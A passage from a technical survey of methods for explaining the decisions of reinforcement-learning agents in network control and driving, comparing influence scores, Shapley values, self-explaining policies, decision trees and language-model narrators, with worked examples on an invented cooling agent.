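The most complete real-time example is *SIA* (Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026), a system for agents that control mobile networks. The paper tests it on three agents, one that picks the bitrate of a video stream, one that decides which users an antenna array serves, and one that divides radio capacity among types of traffic. SIA first turns each measurement into a symbol. In the paper's example, the measurement is throughput, which has just risen from 12.3 to 15.7 megabits per second.

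1. The rise is 27.6%, which is above a threshold of 5%, so the direction is "inc" (increasing).
2. The new value is at the 72nd percentile of the values seen so far, so the level is "High", the label for the 60th to 80th percentiles.
3. A forecaster predicts 14.9, 13.2, 11.8 and 9.7 for the next four steps. A line through these falls by about 1.7 per step, which is at the 23rd percentile of earlier slopes, so the trend is "Dropping".

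The program records this as inc(throughput, High, Dropping).

The percentiles move as new readings arrive, so a reading of 15.7 could be High in a quiet week and Medium in a busy one. To check even the "very low" in a triggered-action statement, an auditor therefore needs both the reading and the percentile boundaries from that step.

The symbols come from *SymbXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system by an overlapping team. SymbXRL describes a measurement by its direction of change and its quartile, and draws the agent's behaviour as a graph of symbolic actions and the transitions between them. For the agent that divides radio capacity, the graph has 180 nodes, compared with 31,752 for an older tool that used raw numbers. SymbXRL also used the stored symbols to replace some of the antenna agent's actions with ones that had earned higher rewards in similar states,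 which raised the agent's median cumulative reward by about 12%. SymbXRL summarizes how an agent usually behaves, and SIA added forecast trends and a score for single decisions.

Such short symbols are easy to misread. Duttagupta and colleagues define the quartile as the relative size of the current value, but they interpret inc(users, Q4) as a significant increase in the number of users. By their definition, it means that the number rose, perhaps only slightly, and is now in the top quarter.

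### The influence score

SIA keeps a separate graph for each measurement, which records how often the agent took each action under each symbol. With three directions, five levels and three trends, a measurement has at most 45 symbols. When the agent acts, the program scores every measurement in four steps.

1. It looks up how often the agent has taken each action under the measurement's current symbol. This gives a distribution Pₖ(a), where k is the measurement and a is the action.
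2. It averages these distributions over all the measurements to get a baseline, P̄(a).
3. It computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Pₖ from the baseline, which is the sum over actions of Pₖ(a) × ln(Pₖ(a)/P̄(a)). This is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart.
4. It multiplies the divergence by an alignment weight. For actions on a scale, the weight is 1 if the agent did what it has most often done under that symbol, and it shrinks towards 0 the further the action is from that.

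In one run, the antenna agent reduced the capacity allocated to a group of users at step 9, and the data sent to them fell. At step 11, the measurement of that data entered the VeryLow category, its influence score jumped to nearly 0.8, and the agent immediately raised the group's allocation. In words, this is almost exactly "raised the allocation, triggered by a very low data rate, influence 0.8".

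Jabbari and colleagues call this a clear causal chain, but the score comes entirely from counts of the agent's past actions. They do not report changing only the data reading and rerunning the policy to see whether it still raised the allocation.

The cooling agent, which starts the fan exactly when temperature is high and never reads the load, shows why that matters. Suppose SIA has counted the 100 logged steps using only "high" and "low" as symbols, and both readings are now high. The fan ran in every high-temperature step and in 90% of high-load steps, so the baseline probability of "fan on" is 0.95. Running the fan is the most common action under both symbols, so both alignment weights are 1. The scores are:

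- temperature: 1 × ln(1/0.95) = 0.051
- load: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.95) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.021

(These calculations, and the variations on them below, apply the published formula to the invented log and are not Jabbari and colleagues' own.) Load's score is two-fifths the size of temperature's, even though load had no part in the action.

The formula can also give a real influence a score of zero. If every measurement predicts the same distribution of actions, the average equals that distribution, so every ratio in step 3 is 1 and every logarithm and score is 0. If load and temperature had always agreed in the log, both would score zero even in a step where the temperature reading alone had started the fan.

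So the score measures how far one input's prediction differs from the average prediction, and it depends on which other inputs are on the list. If someone installs a second thermometer that always agrees with the first, and the policy does not read it, the baseline rises to 0.967, each thermometer's score falls to 0.034, and load's rises to 0.046. Load is now the leading reason, although neither the policy nor the action has changed. In a step with high load and low temperature, the original thermometer scores 0.60 instead of 0.051, although the policy uses it the same way in both steps.

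The maximum score also depends on the number of inputs. With n measurements, each measurement's own distribution makes up 1/n of the baseline, so no score computed with natural logarithms can exceed ln n. That limit is 0.69 for two measurements and 2.30 for ten. An agent with two measurements could therefore never produce an "influence 0.8", which is about a third of the maximum for an agent with ten.

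Counts also take time to build up. Jabbari and colleagues acknowledge this cold-start phase and suggest filling the graphs in advance from recorded runs. Early on, a symbol that has occurred once gives a probability of 1 to whatever the agent did that time, and the score does not show how few observations it is based on. Using more than seven categories lengthened this phase, and fewer than three made the explanations too generic, which is partly why the researchers chose five levels and three trends.

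### What the speed buys

SIA takes 0.65 ms on average to explain a decision by the video agent, which has the most inputs of the agents tested. It spends about 0.10 ms on the symbols, 0.27 ms on updating the graphs and 0.28 ms on the scores. Two standard tools, SHAP and LIME, took 141 ms and 159 ms on the same task.

Whether 141 ms is too slow depends on the control loop. Jabbari and colleagues describe network loops with time limits of tens of milliseconds, which both older tools would exceed. They also place SIA in a radio controller with a one-second loop, where either older tool could explain a decision in time. Saulières mentions a separate finding that LIME is too slow for real-time use.

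The difference arises mostly because SHAP and LIME query the model on altered inputs, whereas SIA never runs the policy. An auditor could reproduce the 0.021 for load exactly from the stored counts without learning that the policy ignores load.

SIA's summaries of many decisions helped its developers find what looks like a design fault in the video agent. The agent received bandwidth as three past values, the current one and four forecasts, but it received throughput as seven past values and the current one. The researchers measured how informative each value was about the agent's action. For throughput, the most informative value was two steps in the past, and they concluded that the agent had learned which positions in the list mattered for bandwidth and wrongly applied the same positions to throughput. After they gave the inputs the same layout, the gain in average bitrate over an agent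 without forecasts rose from 1.8% to 9.0%. This is only weak evidence for their diagnosis, because the redesigned agent also received forecasts of throughput and delay, which came from a different forecasting model.

An optional module uses the graphs to overrule the agent when another action has earned more reward under the same change of symbols. It raised the capacity-sharing agent's cumulative reward by 25.7%. When the module overrules the agent, the stored counts help determine what happens, and an explanation of the policy alone would describe an action that was not carried out.

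### LIME

LIME generates inputs close to the one being explained, runs the model on them, and fits a simple surrogate model to the results. The surrogate's weights are the explanation. For the cooling agent, with high coded as 1 and low as 0, a linear surrogate gives temperature a weight of 1 and load a weight of 0, because the fan follows the temperature exactly. This explanation is correct as a reason in the behaviour.

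A neural policy is rarely that close to linear, and when it isn't, the coefficient depends on which nearby inputs the program sampled. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that LIME's explanations can vary greatly. It found SHAP more stable, but its comparison did not involve reinforcement learning. *Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management* (2025) fitted LIME to an agent that divides a radar's time among its tasks. A version that replaced the usual fit with a deep-learning component imitated the agent better but took longer per decision.

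### Shapley values

SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. To explain a policy, the analyst treats the input values as the players and the probability of the chosen action as the payoff. Let v(C) be that probability when only the inputs in the set C are known. The Shapley value of input i is the average change in v when i joins the inputs already known, taken over every order in which the inputs could arrive:

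φᵢ = sum over all sets C without i of [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C with i) − v(C)]

where n is the number of inputs and |C| is the number of them in C. With two inputs there are only two orders, so load's value is half of [v(load) − v(none)] plus half of [v(both) − v(temperature)].

The formula is appealing because it is the only one that meets four conditions at once, as Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) set out in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. The values add up to the difference between v with all inputs known and v with none. Inputs that contribute equally get equal values. If an agent mixes two policies at random, the values mix in the same proportions. An input that never changes v gets a value of zero.

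None of these conditions defines v. A policy takes a complete observation and returns an action, and it has no output for an observation with the temperature missing. The analyst has to fill the gap somehow, and there are two common ways to do it. One is to draw the missing reading from all logged steps, as if the inputs were independent. The other is to draw it only from logged steps that match the known readings, which keeps the correlation. For the cooling agent with both readings high, they give the following results (again worked out for the invented log):

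| | Inputs varied independently | Logged correlation kept |
|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v(temperature) | 1 | 1 |
| v(load) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| v(both) | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of temperature** | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **Shapley value of load** | 0 | 0.2 |

Both columns contain correct Shapley values, and both pairs add up to 0.5. They differ because someone who knows only that load is high can guess that the room is probably hot, and so that the fan is probably on. In the right-hand column, load gets credit for that information. The condition that an irrelevant input gets zero does not prevent this, because learning the load changes v from 0.5 to 0.9 in that column.

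Beechey and colleagues mainly keep the correlation. One reason to do so is that varying inputs independently creates combinations that never occur, and a network's output on a combination far from its training data may have little to do with how it behaves in use. *ReShap* (2026), which uses Shapley values to turn a trained policy into a readable one, makes the same choice for this reason. But if a triggered-action statement is meant as a reason in the behaviour, an auditor who flips the load reading will find that the action stays the same, and only the left-hand column predicts that. An accurate label for the right-hand 0.2 would be something like "how much the load reading helps an observer to guess the action".

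The way missing information is handled can change the coefficients even for a single decision. In an example by Beechey and colleagues, a self-driving car turns right at a sign that gives the direction and distance to its destination. One version of the car uses only the direction and picks a turn at random if the direction is hidden. Another turns right if either the direction or the distance is visible, and picks at random if both are hidden. Both versions turn right when the whole sign is visible. The direction gets 0.5 and the distance 0 for the first car, while each gets 0.25 for the second. The coefficients differ only because the cars would act differently with part of the sign covered, which a log of normal driving would not show.

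A Shapley value can also measure influence on something other than the action. Many agents learn a value function, which estimates the total reward still to come. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, argues that Shapley values computed on this function bear no relation to how the agent behaves or how well it performs. At the junction, both routes are equally long, so the sign influences which way the car turns but not how far it travels.

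So even "Shapley value 0.2" can't be checked unless an auditor knows which output the analyst explained, how the analyst filled in the missing inputs and which data they used to do so. To check SIA's score, the auditor needs to know the measurements included, the base of the logarithm, the percentile boundaries and the counts at that step. Someone with all these details could recompute either number. Depending on these details, an analyst could truthfully report 0, 0.2, 0.021 or 0.046 for load in the same cooling step.

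### Shapley values fast enough for a loop

An exact Shapley value needs v for every subset of the inputs, and n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets. That is 4 for the cooling agent, 8,192 for an agent with 13 inputs and about 69 billion for one with 36. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) avoids this computation by training two neural networks. The first predicts the policy's action probabilities from incomplete observations. The second outputs the Shapley values, which the program then adjusts so that they add up to the right total. Once trained, the second network explains a decision in a single pass.

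In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, the researchers could compute the exact values, and the networks' average squared error fell below 0.01. A squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which for an action probability is half the difference between load's two values in the table above.

Beechey and Şimşek also trained the networks on a version of the game with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, where training took no more updates than on somewhat smaller versions. No one can compute exact values for a game of that size. They point out that a low training error for the second network shows that it has learned to explain the first network's approximations, which may differ from the true values. The auditor then has to rely on one unreadable network to explain an unreadable policy, but can still spot-check the explanations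 against slower methods.

The networks can also fall behind an agent that keeps learning. When Beechey and Şimşek trained them alongside an agent with one or two network updates per policy update, the error in the explanations rose sharply just as the agent was improving fastest. With 10 or 50 updates, the error stayed fairly low.

*Verifying Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Network Slice Admission Control* (2025) applies the group's framework to an agent that decides which requests for a share of a mobile network to accept, so these methods are starting to be applied to the same kinds of controller as SIA.

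### Policies that add up their own reasons

All the coefficients so far come from a program that runs beside the policy. A self-explaining neural network puts them inside it. The network's score for each action is a weighted sum

θ(x) · h(x)

where x is the observation, h(x) is a list of features or concepts, and θ(x) is a list of weights, which the network computes afresh for every observation. An ordinary linear model would use the same weights every time. The weights and features can be read off at each step, and multiplying them gives each feature's exact contribution to the score.

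*Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra, 2025) trains such a policy for phones that choose which base stations to connect to. Each phone receives 13 numbers, such as signal strengths and how busy each station is. The researchers used these numbers directly as the features, so nobody has to guess what a learned concept means. One variant also adds a constant term for each action, to absorb any general preference for it. The table shows the returns over 15 test episodes. Dynamic Selection is the best heuristic now in use, according to the paper.

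| Policy | Mean return | Median return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 1.803 ± 0.247 | 1.890 |
| Self-explaining network | 1.805 ± 0.200 | 1.807 |
| Self-explaining network with constant term | 1.780 ± 0.239 | 1.799 |
| Dynamic Selection | 1.428 ± 0.219 | 1.456 |

The self-explaining network loses no return by the mean and about 4% by the median. Given how much returns vary, 15 episodes are too few to tell which figure is closer to the true loss. The loss can be larger, because training penalizes weights that change abruptly between similar observations, and returns fell as Nowosadko and colleagues increased this penalty. They say the method's main limitation is that its explanations are sensitive to the size of the penalty.

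The policy adds up these coefficients to choose an action, so they are more plausibly reasons in the computation than anything SIA or SHAP produces. But this applies only to the last step. The weights come from a neural network with three hidden layers of 256 units each, and the explanation doesn't show how that network arrived at them. Nowosadko and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty this introduces.

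The cooling agent's weights can hide which reading controls the fan. Suppose that high readings count as +1 and low readings as −1, and that the fan starts when the weighted sum is positive. The obvious solution gives temperature a weight of 1 and load a weight of 0. Another solution always gives temperature a weight of 0, and gives load a weight of +1 when the two readings agree and −1 when they disagree. Both solutions start the fan in the same steps. When both readings are high, the second solution's explanation is "load +1, temperature 0", which correctly describes the final sum. Yet flipping the load reading also flips its weight, so the fan keeps running. Temperature still determines whether the fan runs, but it does so through the network that sets the weights.

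The penalty on abrupt changes is meant to discourage solutions like this one, in which a weight swings from +1 to −1 because a single reading changed. Its effect depends on its size, and the main comparison used a small penalty (0.001). Replaying with one input changed is therefore as useful for a self-explaining policy as for any other.

To validate their method, Nowosadko and colleagues averaged the contributions over many decisions and compared the results with three established attribution methods. The results agreed strongly with DeepLift and InputXGradient, and at best weakly with a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values. The agreement with InputXGradient is less informative than it looks. InputXGradient multiplies each input by the rate at which the output changes with it. If the weights barely change around a given observation, this rate is almost the same as the weight, so the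 two methods agree whether or not either gives a good explanation.

Readers still have to interpret the contributions, even when they are exact. In one decision, a phone dropped a base station. The researchers suggest it did so because another station had a stronger signal and higher utility, and because the phone's own utility was low, but they call this interpretation hypothetical.

### Trees and concepts

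A decision tree tests one condition after another until it reaches an action, and the conditions it tested are everything the policy computed at that step. It has no hidden network to set its weights. The simple cooling policy is a tree with a single test. *Symbols and Neurons*, a review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano of 273 studies that combine deep learning with symbols, found that trees and sets of rules are still the most common form of explanation.

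Reading the path still takes care, because a tree can test a variable that doesn't affect the action, as the two-branch cooling policy does with load. Trees can also be too large to read easily. Jabbari and colleagues report that METIS, an earlier tool that imitates network controllers with decision trees, produced trees of 3,200 to 5,000 nodes and needed about 30 minutes to retrain. A single path may still be short, since no path in a perfectly balanced tree with 5,000 nodes has more than 12 tests, but checking what the agent would do in general requires reading the whole tree.

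It also matters whether the tree or the network chooses the agent's actions. If an engineer fits a tree to a network but the network still chooses the actions, the tree's path explains the tree's output and is only a guess about how the network reached its own. If the tree replaces the network, the path shows how the action was chosen, but the agent may perform worse. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) says that readable controllers extracted from networks typically lose some of the performance that justified using a network, and that the loss may be unacceptable for complex robots. Stan and colleagues note that some researchers regard the trade-off between accuracy and readability as a myth.

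A concept bottleneck is a compromise for agents whose raw inputs, such as camera images, mean little to people. One network turns the input into a few named concepts, like "pedestrian ahead" or "road wet", and a second, often simpler part chooses the action from the concepts alone. The explanation lists the concepts and how much each contributed to the action. People can test the explanation by overwriting a concept and checking whether the action changes.

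The weak point is that a concept is usually a number between 0 and 1, and a number can carry more than its name suggests. Suppose a cooling policy has one concept, "servers busy", and the first network produces these values:

| | Temperature high | Temperature low |
|---|---|---|
| Load high | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Load low | 0.09 | 0.07 |

When rounded to yes or no, the concept's value is always correct about whether the servers are busy. But its second decimal place encodes the temperature, and a second network that starts the fan at 0.93 and 0.09, but not at the other two values, reproduces the original policy exactly. The explanation "fan on, because servers busy: 0.93" therefore gives the wrong reason, even though the concept is accurate and the action was computed from it.

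Ordinary training can produce such a code unintentionally, because it rewards the first network for passing on whatever improves the action. Rounding the concept before it reaches the second network removes the code. The fan then follows the load, and its action matches the original policy's in only 90 of the 100 logged steps. That mismatch would at least alert the designers that a concept is missing.

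## Systems that write the reason with a language model

People who run a network or ride in a self-driving car usually want a sentence rather than a coefficient. A program can produce that sentence from a template, filling gaps in fixed wording with computed values. Other systems use a narrator, a language model that receives data about an agent and writes an explanation of what the agent did. In some newer systems, a single model writes its reason and then chooses the action. These designs differ in how much of the sentence a reader can trace back to a measurement.

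| Design | Comes from a log or a calculation | Can come from the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Template | Condition, action, number | Nothing, though the designer chose the connecting words |
| Narrator | State, action and coefficients, if the model copies them correctly | Mechanisms, purposes, emphasis, and words like "because" and "only" |
| Agent that writes before it acts | Nothing, unless another program checks the text | The whole sentence |

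### Filling in a template

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, use a language model only to interpret the question. One of their agents tilts the antennas of a simulated mobile network up or down by one degree at a time. If an operator asks "When will you uptilt?", the answer takes four steps:

1. A language model translates the question into a database query, which retrieves the recorded steps in which the agent tilted an antenna up.
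2. A program replaces each measurement with a level, such as Low or Medium. An expert can set the boundaries, or a small decision tree can find them.
3. A clustering algorithm groups similar steps. The program drops rare combinations of levels and keeps each level that is the same throughout a group.
4. A template joins the remaining levels with "and", joins the groups with "or", and adds a percentage to each group.

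A mistake in the first step would produce a correct answer to the wrong question, but an auditor could find the mistake by reading the query. The researchers also had three language models write the final text from the data, but kept the template because the models left out some information and made mistakes in presenting the rest.

The 19.31% after the first group of conditions in the paper's sample answer needs a label, because an operator can't tell what it is a percentage of. Terra and colleagues tested several weights for their rules, including the share of steps with a given action that met the condition, and the share of steps meeting the condition in which the agent took that action. If a condition held in 10 steps, and the agent tilted up in all of them and in 990 others, the first weight is 1% and the second is 100%.

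A template also does not guarantee that the condition it prints mattered to the policy. The cooling agent's policy never reads the load, but its log shows high load in 45 of the 50 steps in which the fan ran. If the clustering puts all 50 steps in one group, the 70% threshold that Terra and colleagues settled on discards the five low-load steps. The template then prints that the agent starts the fan when temperature is high and load is high. The condition about load is wrong, even though it comes from the log.

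This work stands out because the researchers turn the explanations back into rules and test them. They first check how often the rules give the action that the agent took in the recorded data, which is a weak test because the explanations came from the same data. They then run the rules in the environment in place of the agent. The results for the antenna agent show why the two tests need to be interpreted separately.

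| Controller | Matches the agent's recorded actions (%) | Total reward in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original neural network | – | 11.08 |
| Rules with two levels per measurement | 70.4 | 10.88 |
| Rules with six levels, adjusted to match the agent better | 80.2 | 10.10 |
| Rules with six levels, unadjusted | 78.9 | 9.94 |

The rules that least often matched the agent earned the most reward. Terra and colleagues argue that an explanation becomes more trustworthy if following it completes the task. That seems right if the goal is to replace the network with readable rules. But a high reward shows only that the rules control antennas well, not why the network acted as it did.

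### Early narrators

Researchers trained networks to produce reasons before today's language models existed. In work published in 2018 and 2019, Upol Ehsan and colleagues recorded people thinking aloud while they played the arcade game Frogger. They then trained a neural network to translate an agent's game states and actions into similar remarks. They called this rationalization, which they described as explaining the agent's behaviour as if a person had done it. The network therefore gave reasons that a human player might have had, and its training did not compare them with the agent's policy.

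HEX-RL, which Xiangyu Peng, Mark Riedl and Prithviraj Ammanabrolu published in 2022, is an agent that plays text adventure games and keeps a graph of facts about the game world, such as where objects are. Its policy uses attention to weigh parts of this graph when it picks an action, and the explanation consists of the facts with the most weight. These facts were inputs to the decision, but a large attention weight does not show that the action would have changed without the fact.

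### Narrating a table of attributions

Current systems usually give the language model some analysis of the policy along with the state and the action. This analysis is needed because language models struggle to reconstruct an agent's policy from its recorded behaviour alone, according to a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues cited in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025). Belouadah's group, at the University of Luxembourg, compared three ways of producing explanations for agents in CartPole and Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent fires engines to set a spacecraft down on a pad.

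Each prompt contains the state, the action, a table of attributions, and descriptions of the game's physics, the agent's goal and common mistakes. The attributions come from Integrated Gradients, which adds up how the policy's output changes as the inputs move from reference values to their actual values. The prompt instructs the model to explain how the action affects the craft's position, speed and angle, and how it helps the craft land safely. The second part requires the model to give a purpose for the action, which the table does not include.

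In the simplest of the three methods, the model writes an explanation in one pass. The second uses tree search. The model criticizes its explanation, rewrites it and scores the new version, and the program keeps the version with the best score. The third fine-tunes models on 500 explanations per game, which OpenAI's o1-preview wrote and people checked. Experts scored explanations for 15 states per game. A soundness score of 2 means the explanation is consistent with the game's physics and the agent's goal, and 0 means it contains an error. The table gives mean soundness in Lunar Lander.

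| Language model | One pass | Tree search | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.93 | 2.00 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.90 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.39 | 1.57 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the two reasoning models among them already scored at or near the maximum. Newer models probably make few mistakes about which way each engine turns the craft, so it is more important to know what a maximum score means.

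Belouadah and colleagues also score fidelity, which depends on whether the explanation mentions the inputs with the largest attributions. A perfect score of 2 therefore shows that the text agrees with the attribution table. If the table misdescribes the policy, an explanation that repeats the error can still get a 2.

The soundness scale can also penalize accurate explanations. One of the paper's examples of a 0 is the sentence "The agent pushes left to move away from the pad", because it contradicts the agent's goal. But a badly trained agent might do exactly that, and an auditor would want to know. An accurate report of the fault would score 0 for soundness, and automatically 0 for fidelity too, while an invented but sensible motive could score 2.

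The researchers then tested whether language models could replace the experts as judges. They took a majority vote of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, all of which had also written explanations in the study. The judges gave the same soundness score as the experts for 76.3% of 198 explanations. Always answering "2" would have matched 74.7%, because the experts gave that score to 148 of them. The judges recognized about two-thirds of the unsound explanations and only one of the 12 borderline ones. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.63 for soundness and 0.61 for fidelity in the results section, although the abstract gives 0.77. The judges did better on a set with more faulty explanations, where they caught 76 of 95 unsound ones. Their serious weakness was that they tended to overrate text that was fluent and partly correct.

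Other designs use several language-model agents. In TalkToAgent, which Belouadah and colleagues attribute to Kim and colleagues (2025), these agents work together to turn a user's question into an explanation of the policy. An auditor would need the messages between the agents as well as the final answer, since any of the agents could introduce a claim.

### From a correct table to an unsupported "because"

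A narrator can make a mistake about the cooling agent even when it reads every number correctly. Suppose temperature and server load are both high, and the agent switches the fan on. The narrator receives the two readings, the action and the correct Shapley values for inputs varied independently, which are 0.5 for temperature and 0 for load. Its prompt also includes the information that busy servers give off heat and that the agent's goal is to protect the equipment. The narrator might then write, "The agent switched the fan on because heavy server load had heated the room and put the equipment at risk."

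| Part of the sentence | Where it came from | Is it supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The fan came on | Action log | Yes |
| Load was high | Load reading | Yes |
| The room was hot | Temperature reading | Yes |
| The load had heated the room | Description in the prompt | Not for this step |
| The equipment was at risk | Goal in the prompt | No |
| "Because" | The narrator | Only for the temperature reading |

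Replaying the step with the temperature reading set to low would turn the fan off, so "because the temperature reading was high" correctly explains the agent's behaviour. The narrator instead gives the load as the reason, one step further back in the causal chain, which makes the explanation a claim about the world. Whether that claim is right depends on what heated the room, and the table of attributions doesn't contain that information.

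A judge with the same prompt would probably still give the sentence full marks on the Luxembourg scales, because it fits the physics and the goal in the prompt and refers to the only input with a positive attribution.

The error could mislead a technician if the temperature sensor breaks and always reads low. The technician may expect the fan to start when the servers get busy, but it won't. A safer narrator would write that the fan came on and that the policy leaves it off when only the temperature reading is changed to low. Writing this requires replaying the decision with the changed reading.

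### A narrator that runs simulations

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a system in which a language model controls a traffic simulator. Some of the same researchers had earlier developed CEMA, which explains a self-driving car's behaviour by re-simulating traffic. The vehicles in the AXIS tests run planning algorithms, not learned policies, but the method can be applied to any policy that a simulator can run.

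The language model can issue four commands. "Remove" deletes a vehicle from the start of the simulation, "whatif" forces a vehicle to perform a manoeuvre at a given time, "add" inserts a vehicle, and "what" looks up what a vehicle was doing. Suppose a user asks why vehicle 0 moved into the left lane:

1. The model receives the recorded positions and manoeuvres as text and asks to remove vehicle 1.
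2. The simulator runs the scene without vehicle 1, and vehicle 0 stays in its lane.
3. The model writes a draft explanation that names vehicle 1 as the cause.
4. It then asks what would have happened if vehicle 0 had stayed in its lane. The simulation gives lower scores for safety and efficiency.
5. After at most ten rounds, the model writes a final answer from everything it has seen.

The simulation supports the explanation "because of vehicle 1" in a way that a table of attributions does not, because somebody could rerun the simulation and get a different result. The claim is about how vehicle 0 behaves in simulated traffic where the other vehicles also react to the change.

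The language model still generates the wording, so an explanation can go beyond what the simulations show. The 2025 preprint by Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues quotes an explanation by DeepSeek R1 which states that vehicle 0 changed lanes "exclusively" to avoid vehicle 1. The explanation cites two simulations as support, one without vehicle 1 and one without its manoeuvre, and vehicle 0 didn't change lanes in either. These results show that vehicle 1's manoeuvre was necessary for the lane change. They don't show that it was the only necessary condition, because a free left lane may also have been necessary and neither simulation blocked that lane.

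The language model also chooses which experiments to run, so it can miss a cause by never testing for it. In two of the ten scenarios, another driver behaved irrationally. The models mostly ignored this and never forced a vehicle to act irrationally in a simulation. Three scenarios contained a hidden vehicle. Even with a warning in the prompt that there might be one, the models either missed its influence or treated every other vehicle as hidden.

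The quantitative results also come from a language model, Claude 3.5, which compared each explanation with one by the researchers and rated its correctness from 1 to 5. AXIS raised the average for all five language models tested, from 3.00 to 3.23 for GPT-4.1 and from 3.59 to 4.23 for o4-mini (which the text of the paper calls o1). The standard errors are around 0.3. The comparison also favours AXIS, because the researchers used the judge's own ratings to pick the best AXIS round for each question, while explanations written without the simulator had no rounds to choose from.

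The judge also had to predict the vehicle's goal and next action. Without an explanation, it was right about the goal 56% of the time and about the action 53% of the time. The best AXIS explanations raised both figures to 73%, while those written by DeepSeek R1 lowered both to 50%. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that the longer explanations of reasoning models confused the judge. They acknowledge the judge's biases and say future work should include human participants.

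### A car that writes its reason before it steers

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents an NVIDIA driving model that writes its reason before producing a path, unlike a narrator, which describes a decision that has already happened. The system receives images from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. A vision-language model then writes a short text, called a chain of causation, that links a decision to things in the scene, such as slowing down to a vehicle ahead. A second network, the action decoder, produces the path for roughly the next six seconds.

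The model learned to write these texts from labelled recordings of driving. For sudden reactions, the labelled moment is about half a second before the car changes what it is doing. Human labellers first watch the two seconds up to that moment and list the things that could have influenced the driving. They then watch the next six seconds, pick the decision from a fixed list, and write an explanation that mentions only things they listed earlier. Models such as GPT-5 label most of the data in a similar way, but also receive the car's later path. People label or check about 10% of the data.

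This procedure prevents explanations from mentioning events that had not happened yet, a common fault in earlier datasets, but it cannot establish why the driver acted. Suppose a car slows down when a pedestrian is standing at the kerb and the vehicle ahead is braking. The labeller writes down the more convincing reason without asking the driver. Ehsan's players, by contrast, commented on their own moves. The guidelines for checking labels also settle some cases by convention. For example, if a car stops in a queue at a red light, labellers should choose the stopped vehicle in front over the light as the cause.

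NVIDIA used GPT-5 to evaluate the labels as well, by having it answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples. Its answers matched people's 92% of the time. In GPT-5's evaluation, the structured labels scored 132.8% higher on causal relationships than free-form explanations. Where GPT-5 had written the labels, however, it was evaluating its own output.

After learning to imitate the labels, the model goes through reinforcement learning with separate rewards for the quality of the text, as rated by a large reasoning model, for agreement between the text and the path, and for the quality of the path. According to the paper, this stage improved the quality of the text by 45%, again as rated by a model, and agreement by 37%.

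Agreement between the text and the car's path is useful, because if a car announces a stop and then accelerates, either the driving is unsafe or the description is wrong. But agreement does not show that the text caused the path, and the model's design gives specific reasons to doubt that it did.

The action decoder can draw on everything the vision-language model has stored about its input, including the camera images, the car's past motion and the text, as *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) also describes. So it could produce a braking path from the images alone, without using the sentence about braking. The text and the path would still agree because both depend on the images, just as load and temperature can be correlated because both vary with the hour of the day.

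Rewarding agreement doesn't rule this out. A model can earn the reward by making the path follow the text, or by getting better at writing text that fits the path it was going to take anyway, and both raise the score by the same amount. The paper also explains that reinforcement learning benefits from representing the path as 128 discrete tokens within the vision-language model, whereas the car in use follows a continuous path from the separate decoder. Agreement between the text and the tokens then has to carry over to the path that the car drives.

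NVIDIA reports that its driving model, which writes out its reasoning, plans up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that outputs only paths. This suggests that the reasoning helps. It might help during driving, because the decoder reads the text, or during training, because practice at naming relevant objects improves how the model represents the scene. Telling these apart requires changing the text while keeping the images the same and checking whether the car's path changes.

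### How long a sentence takes

Template systems take almost no time beyond computing the coefficients. Language models are slower, and the number of times a system has to call one gives a rough idea of the added time.

| System | Work for each explanation |
|---|---|
| Terra and colleagues | One call to interpret the question, then a database search, clustering and a template |
| Belouadah and colleagues, one pass or fine-tuned | One call |
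| Belouadah and colleagues, tree search | 16 calls |
| AXIS | About 11 calls and five simulations, for a typical five rounds |
| *Alpamayo-R1* | 99 milliseconds for the whole decision, including the path |

The figure for AXIS assumes one call to the language model to choose each simulation, one to write each draft, and one for the final answer. Fine-tuning shifts computation to an earlier stage. For the smallest Llama model, it took about 45 minutes on one graphics processor, after which a single call was enough.

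*Alpamayo-R1* is the only one of these systems with a measured time inside a control loop. It takes 99 milliseconds, about the same as the tenth of a second between points on its planned path. Its decoder saves time by producing the path in about ten refinement steps instead of writing 128 tokens one after another. It would still be too slow for the mobile-network loops with limits of tens of milliseconds.

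The language model that writes the explanation can run more slowly than the control loop, because the agent's actions don't depend on its output. The system can record the observation, action and coefficients immediately and generate the explanation later. In that case, an auditor needs the stored numbers, the full prompt and the exact version of the language model. With only the explanation, nobody could tell whether "because server load had heated the room" came from a sensor or from the prompt.

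## What can be proved about checking an explanation

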